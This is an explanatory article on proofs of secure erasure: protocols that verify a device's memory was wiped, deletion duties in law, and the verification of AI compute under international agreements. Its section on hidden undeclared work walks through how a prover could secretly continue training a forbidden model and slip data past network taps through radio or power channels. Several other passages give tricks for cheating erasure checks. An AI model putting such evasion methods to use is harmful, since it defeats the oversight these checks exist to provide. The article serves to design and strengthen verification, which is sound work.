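# Proofs of secure erasure in software: verifying that data or model weights have been deleted

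## What a proof of secure erasure is

A proof of secure erasure (PoSE) is a protocol that gives one party, the verifier, evidence that a device has overwritten its memory. The prover is the device together with whoever operates it. The verifier has no reason to believe what the prover reports. If the verifier asks whether the device has deleted a certain file, a program on the device composes the reply. If that program is malicious, or if the operator wants to keep the file, the reply will be "yes" even though the file is still there. A log or directory listing is no more trustworthy, because the same software produces it.

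A proof of secure erasure avoids this problem by checking for new data instead of old data. If the verifier can establish that the device holds as much fresh, unpredictable data as its memory has room for, then there is no room left for anything the memory held before, so the old data is gone from it. The verifier doesn't need to know whether that data was a virus, a customer database or the weights of an AI model (the numbers that make up a trained model).

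Perito and Tsudik's *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010) introduced proofs of secure erasure for cheap embedded devices, such as wireless sensors, which may carry malware and lack the secure hardware that more expensive machines use to report their own state. It proposed wiping everything and then installing clean code, without looking for the malware. Trujillo-Rasua's *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) adds the case of a device that changes hands, where the old owner wants private data erased and the new owner wants assurance that the device has no malware. Engineers are now trying the method on AI servers, and samdorey's *Memory Wipes*, a post from Amodo Design, reports first experiments with Nvidia's H200 chips.

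### A device with eight blocks

In a small example, a device's whole memory consists of eight blocks of 256 bits each. The verifier generates eight random blocks, called the fill, and sends them to the device to write across its memory. The verifier then picks one of the eight positions at random, asks for the block there, and compares the reply with its own copy. Each request and its reply make up a challenge round.

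An honest prover has all eight blocks and always passes. A prover that keeps one block of its old data has room for only seven blocks of the fill, so its retained fraction (the share of the memory that it keeps for itself) is one eighth. The verifier asks for the missing block one time in eight, and the prover then has to guess 256 random bits, which is practically impossible. The other seven times, it passes. A single round is therefore weak evidence, but the verifier can repeat it with a fresh random choice each time. The chance that this prover passes 20 rounds in a row is about 7 per cent.

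The data that fills the memory and the choice of block to check must both be random. If the verifier told the prover to fill its memory with zeros, the prover could keep its old data and answer every query with zeros. If the prover knew in advance that the verifier would ask for block three, it could store only that block and discard the rest of the random data.

A cheating prover cannot reliably do better than dropping a block, even by encoding all eight blocks in the space of seven. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, and the core of their proof is a counting argument. The memory has 2,048 bits. A prover that keeps 256 of them has 1,792 left for information about the fill, and those bits can be in at most 2^1792 different states. Each state fixes the prover's answers to the eight possible questions, and those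 answers together specify exactly one fill. So the prover can answer all eight questions correctly for at most 2^1792 of the 2^2048 possible fills. For every other fill, at least one answer is wrong, so the prover passes a single round with probability at most 7/8.

With m blocks, a cheater who keeps back y bits passes one round with probability at most 1 − 1/m, except on a share of at most 2^(−y) of all fills, where the probability may be higher. If the cheater keeps one bit, these exceptions may make up half of all fills. If the cheater keeps a whole block of 256 bits, the exceptions are negligible, and dropping a block is about as good as any other strategy. The bound holds however much computing power the prover has, which is why Bursuc and colleagues call the protocol unconditional.

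### Hash functions, authentication codes and random oracles

The eight-block protocol needs no cryptography beyond a good source of random numbers, but the verifier has to send as much data as the device can hold. Shorter or less demanding protocols use some standard tools.

A hash function takes an input of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, but changing a single bit of the input gives an output that looks unrelated. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a given output. Comparing short hashes can therefore replace comparing long pieces of data. A hash function can also expand a short seed into a large amount of unpredictable-looking data, so that the device generates the data that fills its memory.

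A message authentication code (MAC) is a function that takes a message and a key and returns a short tag. Nobody can produce the right tag without the key. Normally, two parties share a secret key, and the recipient of a message recomputes the tag to check that nobody altered the message in transit. Erasure protocols can rarely use secret keys, because malware could read any key in the device's memory. The 2010 protocol uses a key that isn't secret. The verifier sends it as the last part of the fill, so that the prover cannot start computing the tag before it has received all the rest.

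A random oracle is an idealized hash function that picks a random output for each new input and returns the same output whenever that input is repeated. Someone who hasn't queried the oracle on a given input knows nothing about its output, so a cheater can learn only as many outputs as it has time to query. Bursuc and colleagues rely on a random oracle in two of their three protocols and cap the number of queries the prover can make before its reply is due.

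Real hash functions are public algorithms, so a proof of this kind applies in practice only to the extent that the chosen function has no shortcuts. In a post, samdorey writes that the hash function in a memory wipe need not be cryptographically strong and only has to behave as a random oracle. Taken literally, behaving as a random oracle is the stricter requirement, because a true random oracle would have all the usual properties that cryptographers want from a hash function. But samdorey seems to mean the narrower requirement that knowing some outputs doesn't help anyone produce others without doing the required computation.

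### What a passed run establishes

A PoSE supports only the claim that, at some moment during the run, nearly all of this device's counted memory held the fill.

The formal definition in Trujillo-Rasua compares a variable in the verifier's memory with one in the prover's. A protocol achieves secure erasure if every successful run contains a step at which the two are equal and as large as the prover's whole writable memory. Bursuc and colleagues use a looser definition, which lets the prover store anything and measures how many bits it must devote to passing. The looser definition seems better for practical purposes, because a device that wrote the eight blocks in reverse order would not hold an exact copy of the verifier's data but would have just as little room for anything else. "Held the fill" should therefore be read as "held the fill, or something just as large from which it could recover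 the fill".

"At some moment" means at a single moment for the whole memory. If the verifier filled and tested four of the eight blocks, and then the other four, the prover could move its old block from one half to the other and pass both tests. The claim also doesn't cover anything after the run. A device can pick up new malware a second later, so Perito and Tsudik have the verifier send the new code immediately after the erasure.

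The largest assumption is that the verifier knows how much memory the device has. If the verifier believes a device has eight blocks but it has a ninth, the device can pass every round while keeping one block of old data. Perito and Tsudik rule this out by assuming that the adversary is a program on the device and cannot change the hardware, and they remark that attestation by software alone is impossible against an adversary who can. The assumption is reasonable for malware on a sensor, but much harder to accept when the prover owns the machine and has had months alone with it. A PoSE needs no secure chip inside the device, but the verifier still has to trust an inventory of the device's memory.

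The proof covers only "nearly all" of the memory for two reasons. First, the program that carries out the erasure has to be stored somewhere. Perito and Tsudik put theirs in read-only memory, where the basic version took 11,314 bytes, and it needed another 200 bytes of working memory to run. They also leave out special regions such as hardware registers and input buffers, whose contents change by themselves. Second, the check is random, so a prover that retains very little will often escape it. A complete result therefore has to state both how much of the memory the guarantee covers and the attacker's chance of success. In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) give both for a memory of 8 KB and 71 rounds, where the guarantee covers 90 per cent of the memory and the attacker's chance of success is limited to one in a thousand.

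The proof covers only the device being tested. A prover that copied its old block to a second machine before the run will still pass honestly, and the copy will survive. A second machine could also help the prover cheat during the run by storing the fill and supplying the answers. Most protocols exclude this kind of cheating, though not earlier copying, by assuming isolation, meaning that the prover can communicate only with the verifier during the run.

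A passed run also does not show that the overwritten bits are beyond recovery in a laboratory. Bursuc and colleagues say that a PoSE is not a data erasure tool in that sense, and Gil-Pons and colleagues explain that removing malware does not require irreversibility. A virus that only a forensic technician could reconstruct can no longer run. Recoverability is a more serious problem for secret data, above all on flash storage. *TrueErase* (Diesburg, Meyers and colleagues, 2012) describes how a flash drive told to overwrite a page usually writes the new data to a fresh page and marks the old one invalid. Software above the drive can no longer read the old page, but forensic techniques can recover it. Filling the drive through its ordinary interface may therefore leave old data in places that the verifier never counted.

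### Neighbouring notions

Organisations sanitise disks before selling or scrapping them. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, defines data sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort. The adversary is a stranger who gets hold of the disk later. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in the draft of the guidelines, describe parties who retrieve residual data from media that have left an organisation. The owner wants the data gone and trusts the tools it uses. TrueErase likewise assumes an uncompromised system under the user's full control. In a PoSE, the potential adversary is the device's operator. Sanitisation can therefore destroy data far more thoroughly than a PoSE, but an outsider who distrusts the owner still has only the owner's word that the data was erased.

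Remote attestation checks that a device's memory holds the expected contents. The verifier, who knows those contents, sends a fresh challenge, and the device computes a checksum over the challenge and its memory. In one known attack, malware compresses the legitimate code, occupies the freed space, and still reproduces the code for the checksum. A PoSE prevents this by replacing the memory's contents with random data, which does not compress. It can be seen as attestation of contents that the verifier has just made up, and Perito and Tsudik treat the two as closely related. The drawback is that the device loses everything in its memory, including its legitimate software.

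Cryptographic erasure applies to data that the owner has stored in encrypted form. Destroying the key makes the data unreadable immediately, whatever the disk's size, and NIST describes the technique as common across encrypted media. Diesburg and colleagues object that somebody must still securely delete the key, and that advances in computing or a flaw in the encryption may expose the data later. The first objection nearly rules out the technique for a distrustful verifier. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, so six would fit in the 200 bytes of working memory in Perito and Tsudik's program. A PoSE is of little use for showing that something so small is gone. It works far better on the encrypted data itself, which is much larger, and a hidden key is useless once every copy of that data is gone.

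Machine unlearning aims to change the weights of a model its owner intends to keep, so that the model behaves as if certain training examples, such as one person's medical records, had never been part of its training. Checking whether this has worked means examining the model's behaviour and what someone can still extract from it. In a PoSE, the verifier never examines the model. If the weights were in the counted memory, the fill replaced them along with everything else there, so no model remains on the device to check for traces of the records.

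## Why a claim of deletion may need proof

When one party asks another to delete a dataset or a model, it may want any of three things:

- Local deletion: the data is gone from certain machines. A company that hands back rented servers, for example, might claim that its model is no longer on them.
- No remaining copy: the data is gone from everywhere, including backups, laptops and other companies' servers.
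- No carry-over: nothing undeclared passed from one period of work on a machine to the next. An operator might claim, for example, that a server starting Monday's job held nothing left over from last week's.

A proof of secure erasure can support a claim of local deletion if the operator can do without everything else in the machine's memory. It can also support a claim of no carry-over, which concerns only what the memory held between two periods of work. It cannot show that no copy remains, because it covers only the device being tested. Most legal duties to delete require that no copy remain, while claims of no carry-over matter mainly in proposals for agreements between states.

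### Deletion duties in law

In January 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed an order against Everalbum, which made the photo app Ever. According to the privacy group EPIC (2021), the FTC complained that Everalbum had promised to apply face recognition only if users turned it on. But the feature was on automatically for users outside three US states, and they couldn't turn it off.

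Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It had 90 days to delete face embeddings (strings of numbers that describe a face) made without users' express consent, as well as any model or algorithm it had developed, even in part, with biometric information from Ever's users.

Before the FTC began requiring companies to delete models, its orders let them keep their algorithms even when they had to delete the underlying data, according to the law firm Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021). Harvard's JOLT Digest reports that FTC Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the change an "important course correction". He contrasted it with cases in which Google and Facebook paid $170 million and $5 billion, respectively, but did not have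 to give up their models.

For each deletion, Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It also had to file a sworn compliance report after a year and produce records within ten days of a written request from the FTC. FTC staff could interview anyone at the company who agreed to talk, and could pose as customers. The order doesn't provide for an outside audit or a technical test of the company's computers.

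In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people a right to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay. The right applies on certain grounds, for example if the organisation processed the data unlawfully. Under Article 12, the organisation normally has a month to tell the person what it has done, and it doesn't have to answer under oath. Article 5 requires the organisation to be able to show that it complies with the regulation's principles, but the regulation doesn't prescribe any technical test of erasure. Article 58 lets a national data protection authority carry out audits and get access to premises and equipment, but the person who asked for the erasure will often have only the organisation's reply to go on.

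The third example is a court settlement. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the AI company Anthropic for downloading their books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. On 5 September 2025, the parties filed a *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) with the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic would pay $1.5 billion under the agreement, which covers 482,460 books, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* (2025). The court heard the motion for final approval on 14 May 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). The court entered final judgment on 20 July 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

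Anthropic agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from the two libraries and any copies that originate from them, according to *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) by the authors' lawyers, Lieff Cabraser. A summary for claimants, *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors' Class Action Lawsuit*, mentions an exception for scanned copies. The company has 30 days from final judgment to destroy the files and must certify the destruction in writing, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. This duty does not cover models, but Anthropic certifies in the agreement that it did not use material from the two libraries in any commercial model.

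In all three cases, the usual evidence of deletion is a statement by the party required to delete. The FTC's version is stronger because the statement is sworn and the agency can follow up on it for years.

A proof of secure erasure (PoSE) could not easily replace these statements, because the duties fall on companies and organisations and don't refer to particular machines. If an Everalbum engineer had kept a copy of a face recognition model on a drive at home, wiping every server in the company's offices would not have erased it. A sworn statement that the company had destroyed all such models would still have been false, and anyone who signed it knowing this could have been prosecuted. The sworn statement therefore covers much more than a PoSE can, although it is weaker evidence.

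A PoSE also destroys everything in the memory it covers, but a company that has to delete one model usually wants to keep the rest of its data. It would have to move that data elsewhere before the wipe, and the verifier would need some way to know that the forbidden model wasn't moved with it. The order against Everalbum even lets it keep material it is legally required to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit. A PoSE is more useful when a machine is about to change hands or start on different work, since its owner then has less reason to keep what is on it.

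### Why negative claims are harder to verify

"We have deleted the model" is a negative claim: it says that the model is not there. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe negative claims as harder to prove than positive ones. A state can easily show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but may need a great deal of varied evidence to show that it lacks one. Similarly, a state can give a credible account of what one research team does, but it can hardly show that no other team is secretly doing forbidden work.

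The asymmetry exists because a single example can prove that something exists, while proving that it doesn't exist requires checking every place it could be and knowing that the list of places is complete. For a file, that list could include any storage device in the world.

Harack and colleagues describe three ways inspectors cope with this. They ask the other side to declare its sites, equipment and activities, which gives them a limited number of concrete claims to check. They look separately for things missing from the declaration. They also account for the use of key inputs that exist in known, finite amounts, such as computing power. If a data centre has 10,000 AI chips and inspectors can account for the work of 9,900 of them, at most 100 are free for hidden work.

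A PoSE applies this third method to memory. The verifier checks that the fill takes up all the space, instead of checking directly that the old data is gone.

This works only if the verifier knows the total. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that secret chip production could make an accounting based on known chips misleading. An undeclared server creates the same problem for a claim about data. A verifier can realistically count the memory in one machine, or perhaps in one data centre, so proving local deletion and no carry-over is feasible. Nobody can count all the storage a government or large company has access to.

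### Checking declared work under an AI agreement

The most developed use for a claim of no carry-over is in Naci Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026). It outlines a system for checking compliance with an agreement, similar to an arms-control treaty, between rival states such as the US and China. The agreement might, for example, require states to run only approved AI models or ban certain uses of them. Cankaya assumes that the prover is a government working with all its domestic companies and that the verifier wants to steal the prover's secrets, so the system has to expose violations while revealing as little else as possible.

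The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Network taps, which are devices that copy the traffic on a link, record everything that enters or leaves a group of AI servers.
2. The taps compute hashes of this traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. The prover keeps the traffic itself, or makes sure that it can reproduce it exactly.
3. The prover writes a manifest, a list declaring what each stretch of traffic was. An entry might state that certain hashes belong to a model's reply to a certain request.
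4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover has to supply the matching traffic, along with details such as the model weights, the software versions and the number of requests that the server processed together.
5. Isolated computers inside the prover's facility, some trusted by the prover and others by the verifier, check the traffic against the hashes and run the computation again. They also check whether the work complied with the rules. Only a minimal result leaves the building.

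If the prover can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it has failed the check. If the repeated computation gives a different output, the parties have to investigate whether the cause was a false declaration or a technical fault.

Random sampling makes this practical. If a fraction p of the declared jobs are false and the verifier checks n jobs at random, the chance of finding at least one false job is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching a prover that lies about 1 per cent of its jobs. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the total number of jobs, even in a very large data centre.

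But the verifier can only sample from traffic that the taps recorded. If a job sends nothing through the taps, the verifier has no hash to pick. Sampling can therefore show that the declaration is true, but not that it is complete. In samdorey's view, memory wipes help to verify completeness when combined with taps, repeated computation and protection against other leaks.

### How hidden data lets undeclared work continue

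Suppose the prover wants to train a forbidden model on servers whose declared job is to answer customers' requests. It could proceed as follows:

1. Before monitoring begins, the prover loads a starting model and some training data into the servers' memory.
2. While the servers answer requests, a hidden program trains the model with whatever computing time is left over. It sends nothing through the taps.
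3. The verifier samples the day's traffic and has the computations repeated. All the replies to customers are genuine, so every check passes.
4. At the end of the day, the half-trained model is still in memory or on a disk. The next morning, the hidden program continues from there.
5. After some weeks, the training is complete. The prover can use the model on the same servers or try to smuggle it out.

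The plan depends on the fourth step. A large training run takes much longer than a day, so if the verifier requires a wipe every night, the prover loses the half-trained model and the training data before the run can finish. The prover then has to reload its approved model and other software through the taps, and the verifier can check those files like any other traffic. So anything on the servers the next morning either came through in that recorded traffic or was small enough to survive the wipe.

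To continue the hidden training, the prover would have to get the half-trained model out before the wipe and back in afterwards. A model with 13 billion two-byte weights takes up 26 gigabytes. The prover could send it through the taps under a false label, but that would leave a record the verifier could sample. It could also try to bypass the taps, for example by sending radio signals or modulating the servers' power consumption. Cankaya thinks such channels can realistically be held below kilobits per second, though not to zero. At one kilobit per second, sending 26 gigabytes would take more than six years, but the prover could send about 11 megabytes in a day, enough for thousands of pages of text. Nightly wipes would therefore prevent the prover from keeping a large model, but not a small file of results.

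The wipe has to cover every machine that can exchange data with the others unobserved. In Cankaya's design for servers that run trained models, the taps sit at the edge of a group of a few hundred or more AI chips. Traffic within the group normally goes unrecorded, so the verifier has to wipe the whole group at once. Otherwise, the prover could keep moving the hidden model to servers that aren't being wiped.

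How often to wipe depends on what the parties want to prevent. With a wipe every night, a hidden job has to finish within a day, but with a wipe every month it could run for weeks. But more frequent wipes leave the servers less time for useful work.

Between wipes, the verifier can use memory challenges, which Cankaya defines as timed questions that a machine has to answer about its own contents. If the prover claims that a server holds an approved model, the verifier requests a randomly chosen part of it and times the reply. A correct and fast reply is evidence that the model is in that server's memory and not somewhere slower or farther away. This also limits hidden data to some extent, because the space the approved model occupies can't hold anything else. But a working server also needs memory for temporary results that change constantly, and a hidden program could use part of that space.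 A wipe leaves no space for a hidden program because the challenged data fills the entire memory, but the server has to stop its normal work.

Cankaya treats memory challenges as an optional addition to the network taps and lists wipes among the supporting defences. This seems right, because a wipe can't detect a hidden job that starts and finishes between two wipes. Wipes also don't help with what he regards as the hardest violation to detect, in which the prover uses an approved model for a forbidden purpose. The verifier would have to find evidence of that by sampling the recorded traffic. For hidden jobs of any length, he suggests comparing the memory and computing power the declared work should need with the servers' actual output. Hidden training would use up capacity, so the servers would answer fewer requests than they should. Power measurements could provide further evidence.

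The whole system is still a proposal. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and asks readers to find flaws in it before anyone tests the design in a laboratory.

### When a declaration is enough

All this is expensive, and in many cases a declaration with a right to inspect may be enough, because a verifier can deter cheating without being certain to detect it. In the model that Cankaya adopts from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, the adversary cheats only if it expects to get away with it. The adversary has no incentive to cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught is greater than the expected gain. Suppose a company would gain $10 million by secretly keeping a model and lose $500 million if caught. Any chance of detection above 2 per cent should then deter it.

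An ordinary regulator can probably achieve that. Several employees would usually know that the company had kept the model, and one of them might tell the FTC. The company would also have to keep signs of the model out of every later product and every record the agency might request. The regulator would not need to examine any server's memory, and the company would run the same risks of exposure with copies that no wipe would reach.

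States sometimes accept agreements without verification too. Harack and colleagues note that the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security. By contrast, states agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after solving the problem of verification, which took decades. If a model has little strategic value, rival states might accept each other's word that they have deleted it.

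The argument is much weaker when the gain from cheating is very large or the chance of detection is very small. A state that believes an AI model will give it a decisive military advantage may accept a high risk of getting caught. It may also be able to keep its employees from talking, and no court can make it hand over its records. A right to inspect doesn't help much if inspectors have to rely on the state's own software to see what is on a disk.

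Inspections can also reveal secrets that the inspected side relies on for its security. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN weapons inspections because he feared they would reveal how his regime protected itself. They argue that a method that reveals only compliance might avoid this conflict between transparency and security. A memory wipe comes close, because the verifier never sees the old data and receives only parts of the fill in reply. The prover still has to disclose how much memory it has and let the verifier confirm the figure, which requires some physical access.

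A prover that gives a wrong reply may be hiding a model or may have a faulty memory chip, so the parties still have to decide how to respond to a failed test. Cankaya warns that false alarms will soon destroy the agreement if the parties treat every wrong reply as a violation, but excusing every wrong reply as a fault would let a cheater use the same excuse. He proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which errors occur in normal use, and agreeing on a series of increasingly detailed investigations that ends in a finding of either technical error or malice.

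## Filling the memory with random data sent by the verifier

The most direct way for a verifier to fill a device's memory with unpredictable data is to generate the data and send it. Perito and Tsudik did this for wireless sensors in 2010, and samdorey describes the same approach for AI clusters.

In the simplest version of the 2010 protocol, the verifier sends as many random bits as the device has writable memory. The device stores them and sends them all back, and the verifier compares the two copies. Unlike in the eight-block protocol, the verifier checks everything at once, so a cheating device that drops any of the data has to guess the missing bits. However, a battery-powered sensor has to receive enough data by radio to fill its memory and then transmit the same amount. Perito and Tsudik call this "woefully inefficient" and look for a shorter reply.

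### A short reply with the key at the end

The shorter reply must still depend on the entire fill. A plain hash does, but a hash function processes its input piece by piece and keeps only a short intermediate result. A cheating device could feed each piece into the hash function as it arrives, discard it, and return the correct hash while keeping its old data.

Perito and Tsudik therefore use a message authentication code (MAC) and put its key at the very end of the fill:

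1. The verifier generates n random bits, where n is the size of the device's writable memory.
2. It sends them in order, and the device writes them to memory. The last k bits, at least 128 of them, are the key.
3. The device computes the MAC of the first n − k bits with this key and returns the resulting tag.
4. The verifier computes the tag from its own copy of the fill and accepts if the two tags match.

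The MACs tested use the key in the first step of the calculation, so the device has to keep all the earlier data until the key arrives. After that, it can start overwriting data it has already processed. The memory therefore has to be full when the key arrives, but not afterwards.

Computing a MAC over the whole memory is slow on a sensor, so Perito and Tsudik also describe a version that covers only some blocks. After the fill, the verifier sends a seed that determines which blocks the device must include. In their example, a 640 KB memory has 5,120 blocks, a cheating device fails to store 51 of them, and the MAC covers 512. They state a detection probability of about 99.94 per cent, but their formula, 1 − (1 − 51/5,120)^512, gives about 99.4 per cent, so the device is about ten times as likely to escape detection as they state. This version is much less likely to detect a device that retains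 only a small amount of data.

### Why the fill doesn't fit into less space

A cheater could try to compress the whole fill instead of dropping part of it, but the counting argument from the eight-block example shows that this almost never works.

If the device has n bits of memory and the cheater keeps y of them for its own data, the remaining n − y bits have at most 2^(n−y) states, and the cheater can reconstruct only one fill from each. The verifier chooses among 2^n equally likely fills, so the share that the cheater can recover exactly is at most

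2^(n−y) / 2^n = 2^(−y).

A cheater that keeps 20 bits has a 1 in 2^20 (1 in 1,048,576) chance of passing, whatever the size of the memory. A clever encoding doesn't help, because a cheater that drops 20 bits of the fill and guesses them has exactly the same chance. Twenty bits is less than three bytes, and any useful program is much longer. If the cheater keeps 100 bytes, the chance is 1 in 2^800.

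Ordinary compression programs work because most files people store have patterns, such as repeated words in a text or repeated instructions in a program. A compressor shortens these files but makes most other strings slightly longer. Nearly all strings of n bits have no pattern that a compressor could use, and the verifier picks from all of them. The cheater could try a thousand compressors on the fill and use the best one, but it would then have to store which one it used, and the n − y bits already include that information. The cheater can still compress its own old data, so y is the size of that data after compression.

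### What the authentication code has to do

The counting argument is a complete proof when the device returns all the random data. But if the device returns only a short tag, the argument doesn't rule out that a cheating device could compute the correct tag from less information than the full data.

Perito and Tsudik sketch a proof that considers two ways of cheating. The first is to compress the verifier's data, which fails because the data is random. The second is to calculate part of the MAC early and discard the data, which they consider impossible without the key. They assume only that the MAC is "cryptographically strong".

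It isn't enough to assume that nobody without the key can produce a valid tag for a new message, which is the usual requirement for a MAC. A standard way to meet that requirement is to hash the message, then apply a MAC to the short hash. A cheater could compute that hash as the random data arrived, keep only the 32-byte result, and produce the right tag once it had the key. The protocol therefore needs a MAC whose tag can't be computed from a much shorter summary of the data made before the key arrives.

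This shortcut doesn't work against the MACs in the 2010 experiments, because they use the key from the start. But the proof sketch doesn't show which other MACs would be safe. Gil-Pons and colleagues also criticize the proof for being informal and not specifying what the MAC must satisfy, and Perito and Tsudik themselves say their protocol needs a more formal treatment.

### Read-only memory and new software

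The program that receives the fill and computes the tag is stored in a small read-only memory, which malware can read but not change. If the program were in writable memory, the verifier would have to leave space for it unfilled, and malware could use that space.

The random data can't fill the program's working memory either, so Perito and Tsudik suggest including the contents of that memory in the MAC. These contents depend only on what the verifier has sent, so the verifier can compute them by simulating the program.

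Many cheap chips have no separate read-only memory large enough for this, but some let the owner lock part of their ordinary flash memory. On the chip in the 2010 experiments, unlocking this part requires connecting a debugger to the device, so malware can't do it. Perito and Tsudik give its size as 4 KB. Their simplest program was more than 11 KB and would have had to be much smaller to fit.

Once the device has passed the test, the obvious way to install new software is for the verifier to send it and have the device confirm that it has arrived. If the radio link is unreliable, the device replies with a hash of the software so that the verifier can detect transmission errors. But if the software fills the memory, the verifier has to send a full memory's worth of data twice, first the random data and then the software.

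To avoid the second transmission, Perito and Tsudik use the new software itself as the fill, in encrypted form:

1. The verifier pads the software to the right length, encrypts it with a secret key, and sends the result together with the random MAC key.
2. The device stores everything and returns the tag as before.
3. If the tag is correct, the verifier sends the decryption key.
4. The device decrypts the contents of its memory, which turns the fill into working software.

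Without the decryption key, the encrypted software looks random, so the device can't compress it, but this protection depends on the cipher. With a 128-bit key, a given piece of software has at most 2^128 encrypted forms, far fewer than the number of possible fills, so the counting argument no longer applies. A cheater with unlimited computing power could find the key and store that instead of the fill, though this is hardly a practical concern when the device is a sensor.

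A more practical gap is that the protocol doesn't specify how the device recognises the verifier. If any sender can start an erasure, an attacker could wipe working sensors or install its own software. The paper leaves this problem open, but mentions one possible solution, which is to store the verifier's public key in the device's read-only memory.

### Measurements on a wireless sensor

Perito and Tsudik tested their protocol on a MicaZ, a wireless sensor with 648 KB of memory. Of this, 512 KB is external flash, 128 KB is flash inside the microcontroller, and the rest is two memories of 4 KB each.

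The radio's nominal speed is 31,250 bytes per second, but it reached only about 11,000 in realistic conditions, so sending a 644 KB fill took about 59 seconds. Writing to flash was faster, at about 60 KB per second. The time to compute the MAC varied a great deal. HMAC builds a MAC from a hash function, here MD5 or SHA-1, while CBC-MAC builds one from a cipher, here Skipjack.

| MAC | Computing time | Energy per byte | Program size | Working memory |
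|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC with MD5 | 28.3 s | 1 µJ | 21,042 bytes | 264 bytes |
| HMAC with SHA-1 | 95 s | 3.5 µJ | 15,960 bytes | 274 bytes |
| CBC-MAC with Skipjack | 88 s | 3.1 µJ | 13,904 bytes | 260 bytes |

Sending the data and computing the MAC therefore take about a minute and a half in total with MD5 and more than two and a half minutes with SHA-1. MD5 has well-known weaknesses, but Perito and Tsudik argue that they don't matter here, because the attacks require about 2^50 calculations and the check ends long before a sensor could do that many.

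The short reply doesn't always save time. If the sensor can send as fast as it receives, returning the whole fill would take another 59 seconds, which is less time than the sensor needs to compute a MAC with SHA-1 or Skipjack. But the short reply does save energy. Karame and Li (2015), in *Secure erasure and code update in legacy sensors*, measured 8.64 microjoules per byte for downloading data to a MicaZ by radio, more than twice the energy per byte of any MAC in the table.

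### A cheaper check for old sensors

Karame and Li kept the idea of sending the whole fill but replaced the MAC with simpler operations. One of them is XOR, which compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Applying XOR with the same string twice restores the original. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The verifier generates enough random blocks of 128 bits to fill the memory, as well as a random secret and a random seed.
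2. The seed determines a shift for each block. The verifier rotates each block by its shift, so that bits pushed off one end reappear at the other, and combines all the rotated blocks with the secret by XOR.
3. It sends the blocks, then the combined result, and finally the seed.
4. The device rotates its stored blocks in the same way and removes them from the combined result by XOR. This leaves the secret, which it returns to the verifier.

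The seed comes last for the same reason as the MAC key in the older protocol. The device needs the seed to learn how far to rotate each block, so it has to keep the blocks until the seed arrives. Without the rotations, it could XOR each block into a running total on arrival and then discard it.

For software updates, Karame and Li propose a version called SUANT, which encrypts the new software with the secret and uses the result as the blocks. A device that recovers the secret has passed the test and can also decrypt the software, so the verifier doesn't have to send another key. SUANT is based on an all-or-nothing transform, which encodes data so that nobody can read any of it without all the encoded blocks.

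On a MicaZ with 648 KB of memory, SUANT took 23.3 seconds and 0.94 joules to recover the key. Karame and Li's implementation of the 2010 update protocol, using HMAC with SHA-1, took 96.6 seconds and 3.87 joules. A faster variant of SUANT processes only half the blocks, chosen at random, which roughly halves the work of reading the memory. They calculate that it would still catch a cheater that kept 1,000 bits with a probability of 99.6 per cent. SUANT needs 371 bytes of working memory, and the part of its program that has to be read-only takes up 6,822 bytes, which fits in the 8 KB of the chip's flash that Karame and Li say can be locked.

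The saving of about 75 per cent in time and energy leaves out transmission and decryption, so the saving for the whole protocol is smaller. At the radio speed that Karame and Li measured, sending the fill takes about 73 seconds and 5.6 joules with either protocol. Including transmission reduces the saving to about 43 per cent of the time and 31 per cent of the energy. The comparison also uses SHA-1, whereas Perito and Tsudik's version with MD5 needed only 28.3 seconds for its MAC, about five seconds more than SUANT's check. On newer microcontrollers, Gil-Pons and colleagues found the two protocols about equally fast.

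The security of the cheaper check is also doubtful. Karame and Li give only a proof sketch, which puts the chance that 1,000 bits of malicious code survive at no more than 1 in 2^56. But rotating a block and then flipping all its bits gives the same result as flipping the bits first and then rotating. A cheater can use this to save space:

- Whenever a block starts with a 1, it flips every bit of the block. All stored blocks then start with a 0, so it doesn't need to store their first bits.
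- It remembers only whether it has flipped an odd or even number of blocks.
- After receiving the seed, it carries out the calculation with the stored blocks. If the number of flipped blocks was odd, it flips every bit of the result.

This method always gives the cheater the right secret and saves one bit in every 128. Over the whole memory, this frees about 5 KB, or 40 times the 1,000 bits in the paper's example. The cheating program would take up some of this space, but the rest could hold other data. The trick works because XOR and rotation are simple operations. It doesn't work on HMAC, where flipping the bits of the input changes the tag unpredictably.

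### Long transmissions and outside help

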